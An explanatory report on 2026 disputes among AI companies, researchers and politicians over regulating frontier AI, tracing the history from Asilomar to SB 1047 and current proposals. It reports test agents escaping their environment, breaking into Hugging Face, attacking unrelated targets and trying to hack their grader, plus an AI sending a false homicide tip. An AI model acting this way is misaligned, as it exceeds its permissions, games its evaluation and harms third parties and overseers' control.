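# Disagreement among AI developers and researchers over regulating frontier AI, and the prospects for a common safety approach

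## What are AI developers and researchers disagreeing about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that train them. During 2026 those companies, their staff, outside researchers and politicians argued over who should test such models, who may stop a release, whether progress should slow down, and whether strict rules would protect the public or mainly the biggest firms. Much of the argument takes place in the United States, where most of the companies are based. In early December members of Congress had several bills and drafts but no agreement on which ideas would survive, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

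### Who the parties are

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind are closed-model companies, which sell access to their models but keep the weights private. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a model's behaviour depends on them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have copies, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or watch what they do with it. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere favour open weights for at least some of their models. Nvidia, which supplies the chips that most of the industry runs on, usually sides with them.

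Commercial rivalry poorly predicts who sides with whom. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI over direction and safety, yet both companies now want common standards. Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with both, is suing OpenAI but supports its call for slower progress. In September, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) described these camps in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, placing Meta and Nvidia on the opposite side.

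Employees do not always agree with their employers. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, went further, leaving the industry in September and accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives.

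Academic researchers such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, don't sell AI models. Neither do campaign groups, but their goals differ widely. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits of every frontier developer. A newer group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and borrowed its approach from the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

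### The incidents of mid-2026

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment, connected to the internet and, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents, and agents from leading companies also interacted with US government websites in ways their makers had not expected, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

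Even so, it changed the debate, because until then the case for slowing down had rested largely on what future systems might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) conceded that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. Now he could point to agents that had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a company with a stake in the debate, and the incidents do not establish it.

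People who reject new rules can use the same incidents. The choice of remedy seems to depend on whether the incidents show an uncontrollable technology or negligence. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that they might show either, but thought it irrelevant which. Courts already deal with negligence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to apply existing liability law before anyone writes more laws. But if developers cannot reliably control what they build, a lawsuit may come too late.

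### Four questions that people run together

AI developers and researchers disagree about how large the risks are, whether development should slow down, who should have authority over it, and whether the public can trust the motives of the people making the proposals. These are separate questions, but in heated arguments people tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to all of them. Someone can fear a catastrophe without wanting a regulator, or distrust Anthropic without thinking the danger is imaginary.

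On a podcast in September, Musk called the danger of AI "very significant" and said that people should believe the many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who describe their models as dangerous (quoted in Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). He answered Amodei's call for a slower pace with "Dario is right". But 정 reports that he is also wary of a joint oversight body through which the large AI companies would lead the industry's rule-making, though the report summarizes his view without quoting him. These positions are compatible, since Musk, who is suing OpenAI, can want it to slow down without wanting it to help write the rules he must follow.

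### How large are the risks?

Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Russell compares trying to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) to Russian roulette. Huang has put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at zero, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

Amodei and Huang contradict each other less than it seems from their numbers. Amodei's one-in-four estimate covers an unspecified range of bad outcomes and has no date, whereas Huang ruled out a single outcome in a single year. Both figures are personal judgements, and neither man has offered a calculation to support his.

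Much of the disagreement lies between these extremes. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but said the companies exaggerate them far beyond the evidence. The remark appears in a sympathetic profile, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). It dates from May 2025, more than a year before the agents' break-ins, so it does not take them into account.

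Others think that the companies worry about the wrong dangers. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from existing harms, including military systems that kill people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shares the fear of losing control of AI but thinks that Anthropic makes matters worse by training Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare, and he wants such speculation removed from training documents. People who consider the danger equally serious may therefore still disagree about which rule should come first.

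### Should development slow down?

Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in AI capabilities without stopping development. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it.

Amodei's main reason for urgency is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. In this sense it is a matter of degree, and he holds that it has begun across the industry. Other writers use the phrase only for an end point. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, use it for the moment when AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. That had not happened when they wrote in November, though some people expected it as early as the following summer. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether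 recursive self-improvement is happening, because they define it differently.

Some proposals would halt AI development rather than slow it. Irreplaceable calls for a halt to all frontier development, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended this view on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Some critics answer his call to slow down by saying that AI cannot be stopped, but that objection applies to proposals like Sanders's.

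Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sees no need for a coordinated slowdown. He thinks that competition and legal liability already give each company reason to move only as fast as it safely can, and that each is free to slow down by itself. President Donald Trump has dismissed the talk of danger to humanity as a hoax that helps China. By contrast, 64% of Americans in a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC thought that AI was developing too fast, though this does not show whether they want pacing, a halt or something else.

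Any agreed speed limit would also need a measure that companies could share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested log-perplexity, which measures a model's average error in predicting the next unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. It is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each unit that actually came next, then averaging over the whole text. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent milestone was around 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

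### Who should hold authority?

AI companies now mostly decide for themselves how to handle the risks of their frontier models. They do this mainly through safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own policy and judges its own results, which is why so many proposals would bring in outsiders.

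One way to verify a developer's conduct is an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer met its own policy or legal duties. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, raises the difficulty of who does the checking and who decides that a result is good enough. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, would be closer to the work. Under Amodei's plan, these evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and could see whether the company trains and deploys its models as it claims.

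Auditors and embedded evaluators can find and report problems, but stopping a model judged too dangerous requires legal authority to forbid its deployment. Amodei's November outline for legislation would give a regulator that authority, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Developers can accept inspection without accepting such a veto, or even a shared pace. 정 reports that Zuckerberg has no objection to independent evaluation but does object to one pace and one set of rules for the whole industry.

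OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed creating a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under government supervision. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Sacks denies that this would be self-regulation. He expects the body to be effectively a government agency, with developers queuing to have their models approved. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have each published a plan. All three support independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagree about the federal government's role, as Constantin (2026) noted in July in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

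American states are also passing AI laws, and Congress has not decided whether federal law should override them, which is called preemption. A company might prefer one national rule to many state ones, but a weak national rule would then override stronger state laws. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can add to.

The White House has endorsed voluntary self-policing but has not fully given up its own claim to authority. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The administration responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Sanders, by contrast, favors binding international rules.

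### What do the proposers stand to gain?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, calling its warnings fear-mongering in the service of a lobbying strategy. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out that the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead.

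The suspicion has a financial basis. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by 정. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public when they raised the alarm in September. Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for years. OpenAI replies that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which at least involved some sacrifice.

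We can't tell from any of this whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from a rule that the public needs anyway. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when AI development and data-centre construction grow. Meta, one of its major customers, is building a business around open models, which a requirement for approval before release could hamper. Commercial gain is also a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he gave up his job at one of the companies he was accusing.

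Motive does matter in drafting the rules. A testing requirement that only a very large company can afford to meet would shut out smaller developers, even if everyone who proposed it were sincere. Gomez says he accepts the need for guardrails and that the dispute is "over who writes them".

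## How did the field come to be divided over regulation?

In January 2017, many of the people who now argue over AI rules agreed on a list of 23 principles, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had brought them to Asilomar in California, where scientists had met in 1975 to set limits on biotechnology. Musk, Hassabis and the physicist Stephen Hawking were among more than 800 early supporters, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

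The organisers had designed the process to find agreement, as the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains. They drew up a list from published reports, surveyed the guests, let small groups rewrite it and then polled everyone on each version. All 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. Such a filter favours wording that costs nobody much. Teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", for instance, but no principle names anyone who would check, or any penalty for a team that cut corners. Even Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook and was a sceptic about existential risk, agreed to the principles, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

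Some signatories already disagreed about which risks mattered most. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that talk of superhuman AI was a distraction from nearer problems. He feared job losses and terrorists using AI much more than a system that decided by itself to kill people. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, later classed the principles among the industry's own efforts and noted that many signatories were wealthy and powerful.

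### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Dario Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI until late 2020, when he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not make them safe. He has denied the popular account that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says they left because arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and people who trust one another should go and pursue their own.

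The two sides disagreed about how an AI company should behave, and regulation played little part. The people who left founded Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Musk and Altman had similarly helped to found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Each new company added a competitor to the race that the Asilomar signatories had hoped to avoid.

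### Present harms and catastrophic risk

A separate dispute began at Google in the same months. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of ever larger language models. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google's managers wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

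Gebru and Bender saw the episode as a matter of corporate power over people now living, while researchers of catastrophic risk were asking whether future systems might escape human control. Both groups distrusted the large developers, so they might have become allies, but by 2023 they were attacking each other's priorities. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published that March, cited the paper by Bender and Gebru as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity". Bender, Gebru and two co-authors objected within days. They argued that the letter exaggerated AI's power and drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from companies that were already exploiting workers and taking people's data.

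Like the opponents of AI laws, they rejected talk of extinction, but they supported regulation. Their reply asked for rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and make them answerable for what they build. Some campaigners tried to bring the two concerns together. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice wrote a companion letter to the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling for licensing and other American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

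### Two letters and a Senate hearing

The pause letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm and tracking of large stocks of computing power. They quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might have to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and they replied that this point had already come.

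More than 31,000 people eventually signed the call for a pause, including Bengio, Russell, Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, also signed, according to The Verge, as quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. Stability AI released its image models for anyone to download, so he seems to have seen no conflict between supporting a pause and publishing model weights. Musk had incorporated xAI earlier the same month.

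Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign the open letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. That limit would have stopped OpenAI at once, while a company with a weaker model could have kept training until it caught up. Altman publicly complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

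Testifying before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Altman instead proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Developers would have to meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and undergo audits by independent experts. He wanted small companies and open-source projects to be spared the burden. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, opposed a new agency and argued for rules on particular uses of AI. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the pause letter and supported an agency despite his low opinion of the reasoning of language models.

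Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed this time, along with senior people from Microsoft and Google. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had resigned from Google in April. Meyer noted that Hinton had held back from criticising companies while he worked for one.

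The obvious reason company leaders accepted the second text is that it didn't require them to do anything. Meyer thought it appealed to them because it made their products seem more powerful without limiting their options. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, gave a more charitable reason for its brevity, saying that people object to small details in longer statements and the main message gets lost. Both explanations fit the signatures equally well. Altman had just asked senators for a licensing agency, which counts against Meyer's explanation because it shows Altman was willing to discuss concrete rules. But Congress was not close to passing a licensing bill, and Altman's proposal did not bind OpenAI either. The White House secured voluntary commitments from the leading companies that July.

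Musk and Wozniak did not sign the sentence on extinction. Nor did any of Meta's leaders, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the sentence, but LeCun was not among the more than 350 signatories, The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported. Bender repeated her objection to both letters, telling people to worry about the "real harms" that companies do in AI's name, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films.

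### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, and people in the field had to take a position on an actual bill. Its sponsors included Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, so some of the organisations behind the earlier letters were now promoting legislation.

In its final form, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. No model then on the market was known to meet both conditions. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would become responsible for the new version if the adaptation used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

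The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft, write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training it. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". The bill defined this mainly as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through such means as biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes that the model committed with little human oversight. Developers could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill also required an annual outside audit from 2026, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

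Under the bill, the developer would still have made the first judgement about risk. Unlike Altman's proposal of the previous year, the bill did not require developers to hold a licence or to get official approval before releasing a model. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

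#### The companies

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules on national security risks. Wiener replied, reasonably, that leaving California would not help because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. He added that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Kwon's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, although Congress was not about to act. In the same month, OpenAI supported a different California bill, on labelling AI-generated content.

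Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Meta, which releases its models' weights openly, objected mainly that the bill would make open release too risky. Others can retrain a published model and remove its safeguards, but the bill would still have required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic withheld its support at first. In July it told Wiener that the state should not enforce particular safety practices before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which practices worked. It preferred to let companies write their own plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions in August. He dropped a proposed new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and removed criminal penalties for lying to it. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care",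 a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. It also no longer let the attorney general seek damages for poor practices that had not yet hurt or endangered anyone.

After these changes, Amodei gave qualified support to the bill, which Anthropic had helped to weaken. He wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. His proposals of November 2026 look like a considerable change from that position, since he now wants a regulator with the power to block a release, a much stronger form of intervention before harm occurs. But the models and the science of testing had both developed in the meantime, so the change need not be a contradiction.

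Musk, whose own company would have had to comply, called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign, some of them against their employers' position.

#### The researchers

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed that it demanded little, since it required no licensing, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make developers strictly liable even after a disaster. They thought it unreasonable to let companies that themselves spoke of catastrophic risk refuse even these requirements.

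LeCun considered existential risk from AI an illusion. He also predicted that if companies were liable for other people's misuse of their models, they would stop releasing open models, which start-ups and universities depended on.

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, objected to regulating models at all. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that lawmakers regulate the bomb, not the motor. He sees safety as a property of the application. This view works well for a motor, whose uses engineers understand, but less well for a large model, because its developers often discover what it can do only after training it, and a user who wants to build a weapon will not apply for permission. Still, the analogy does show a drawback of the bill's approach, which requires the developer to foresee misuse by people it has never met.

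Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created the image collection that helped start the modern AI boom, made a narrower case in Fortune. She supported AI governance in principle but feared that requiring developers to be able to shut models down would deter companies from sharing them, leaving academics and small firms without good models to work on. The final text partly addressed this concern, because the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but it did not remove the liability that worried Meta.

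Each side accused the other of having a financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in Li's start-up, World Labs. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the law; he said he would give up his stake. Neither fact is strong evidence about whether the bill would have worked.

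#### The veto

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used, so strict standards would apply to a large model even when it performed basic tasks.

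Newsom accepted only some of the opponents' arguments. He rejected the view that California had no role, and wrote that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. His worry about small models is also in tension with Li's. A law based on his worry would cover many developers whom SB 1047 had deliberately exempted, unless it regulated uses, as Ng preferred. Newsom asked Li and other academics to help design a better approach, and Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

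In 2023 Altman asked senators for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for AI systems. By May 2025 he had changed his position, and told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before companies released AI systems would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond its earlier call for a six-month pause. Signatories of its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

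Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did people who rarely agree on politics, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and a papal adviser on AI signed too. The Future of Life Institute also listed Mostaque and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of those companies' chief executives signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later counted over 134,000.

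Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described the text as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's launch release, which carries a later date on its website (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell's description is fair if developers could soon satisfy the text's two conditions. But after SB 1047, a broad consensus on how to solve the danger looked distant, because Hinton and LeCun could not agree that a serious danger existed. The text also does not say who would judge whether either condition had been met.

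Even the boundary of the prohibition was uncertain. The statement's page defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin wrote "most" cognitive tasks. A developer could build AI that meets Hardin's definition well before building AI that meets the statement's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that the signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work, according to the Center for AI Safety. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but it does not explain how a moratorium would work.

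Hardin also cited a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have inferred this from the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, but people can want regulation and still want their country to reach superintelligence first.

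### Were there two camps?

The positions of the best-known participants only partly fit the common description of this history as a conflict between those who fear AI and those who want to build it quickly.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Russell | Signed | Signed | For | Signed |
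| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | For | Signed |
| Musk | Signed | Did not sign | For | Did not sign |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Did not sign | Signed | Against | Did not sign |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Did not sign | Signed | For, with doubts, after amendments | Did not sign |
| Hassabis (Google) | Did not sign | Signed | Company against | Did not sign |
| LeCun (Meta) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Against | Did not sign |

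Bengio and Russell were on the same side every time, and LeCun was on the other after 2017. These three fit the story of two camps. Musk and Altman fit it less well, because each sometimes sided with Bengio, even though they took opposite positions on the first three occasions. Gebru and Bender fit neither camp, since they wanted binding rules but rejected both 2023 letters.

Some people appeared to switch sides without changing their minds. Hinton was still at Google in March 2023, and LeCun could sign the Asilomar principles because they required so little. Altman's reversal on licensing is harder to explain away. In 2023 he described a future agency whose rules nobody had written. By 2025 OpenAI had already fought an actual bill and was warning about Chinese competition. Altman's fear of falling behind may have been sincere, but it also served OpenAI's interest in releasing its models.

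## What do the leading companies propose, and where do they overlap?

In June and July 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei published plans within five weeks of one another calling for regulation of frontier AI. A little over a year earlier, Altman had told senators that compulsory government approval would be disastrous. All three backed outside testing and American leadership, but none wanted a broad crackdown on AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's plan.

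The companies had a practical reason to want written rules that summer. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June to restrict foreign access to two models with strong hacking abilities, and that the Commerce Department later lifted the order. The administration then intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was complaining that officials were "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). A company that already faces unpredictable holds on its releases gives up less by accepting a regulator with published criteria.

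Axios compared Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft; Hassabis's to FINRA, which regulates brokers; and Altman's to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Axios also reported that all three wanted bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems. Altman's forum might limit access for a country that broke its rules, but OpenAI's plan for the United States gives the federal tester no power to stop a release.

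### Anthropic's version of an aviation regulator

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly campaigned for transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this was right at the time, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have required useless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, have since resolved that uncertainty. He argues that frontier models should now have to be tested, as aircraft are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

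Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) turned the idea into a list of duties. They would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, but the financial test exempts small firms.

The developer would first test its own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a safety framework and name the executive responsible for it. With each materially more capable model, it would publish a system card describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. Every six months, it would publish a report on its overall risks, including those from any much riskier models it uses only internally.

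Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review covering whether the redactions were justified and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that public money or a shared industry fund pay for them.

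A government agency would then read all this and could act on any of four failures:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, forbid the company to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

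Anthropic's framework is looser than aviation regulation. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, whereas the framework lets a company release a model unless something has gone wrong. The evaluator reviews the company's six-monthly risk report, but doesn't have to do so before a particular release. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency, such as making it sue for every remedy or stopping it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Lawmakers could also begin with a "lighter-touch model". Axios described Amodei as wanting an agency that could block releases from its first day, which is more than the framework requires.

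There is good reason to limit the agency's discretion, because an agency with wide discretion could punish a company for its politics. But if the agency could not act on its own assessment, it would depend heavily on the evaluators. If a developer and a lenient evaluator both called a model safe, the agency could dispute the evaluator's qualifications or access but not the conclusion. Anthropic's rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator are therefore more important than they first appear.

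### Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Its board would include both independent directors and company representatives. Google cites FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid, among its precedents. It argues that such a body could keep up with AI better than an ordinary agency, and could hire people who understand the technology because it could pay market salaries.

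A company would join FARO once it had developed a frontier model. The initial threshold for membership could be 10^26 training operations, but Google thinks computing power is a poor measure of danger and wants to replace this threshold promptly with a test of a model's abilities. Each member would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, matching safeguards, protection for model weights and a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would self-certify to FARO that it had followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.

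Each year, an outside auditor hired by the company would use a standard set of documents to check whether it had followed its framework. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. Auditors might have to examine the models themselves, but only after FARO had adopted technical standards.

In the early years, then, a company could write a weak framework, follow it and pass its audit. Outsiders would struggle to notice because they would see the framework but not the audit. Google wants confidentiality to protect trade secrets and to keep attackers from learning about security flaws, which is reasonable for some findings. Anthropic instead blacks out the sensitive parts and publishes the rest. It is also unclear how firmly Google means to require the audits. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic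 approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's president of global affairs, calls them "independent, voluntary audits".

Google treats everyday AI, such as chatbots, separately and would leave it mostly to existing law, with some additions. A critic at Tech Policy Press objected that this division lets Google help decide which harms count as AI problems.

Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, but the plan he published in July, about three weeks after the white paper, goes further. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would test models, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where security is at stake. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

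The body would test models for dangerous knowledge of hacking and biology, and for signs of deceiving people or evading safeguards. It would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write some in secret so that companies could not train models to pass them. Hassabis would apply the system to open and closed models from any country, and would let the body coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, and the body to be working before the end of the year.

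Requiring a pass before release would let an industry-funded organisation block releases. The white paper's self-certification is a much lighter requirement, so people who mention "Google's FINRA for AI" may mean either plan.

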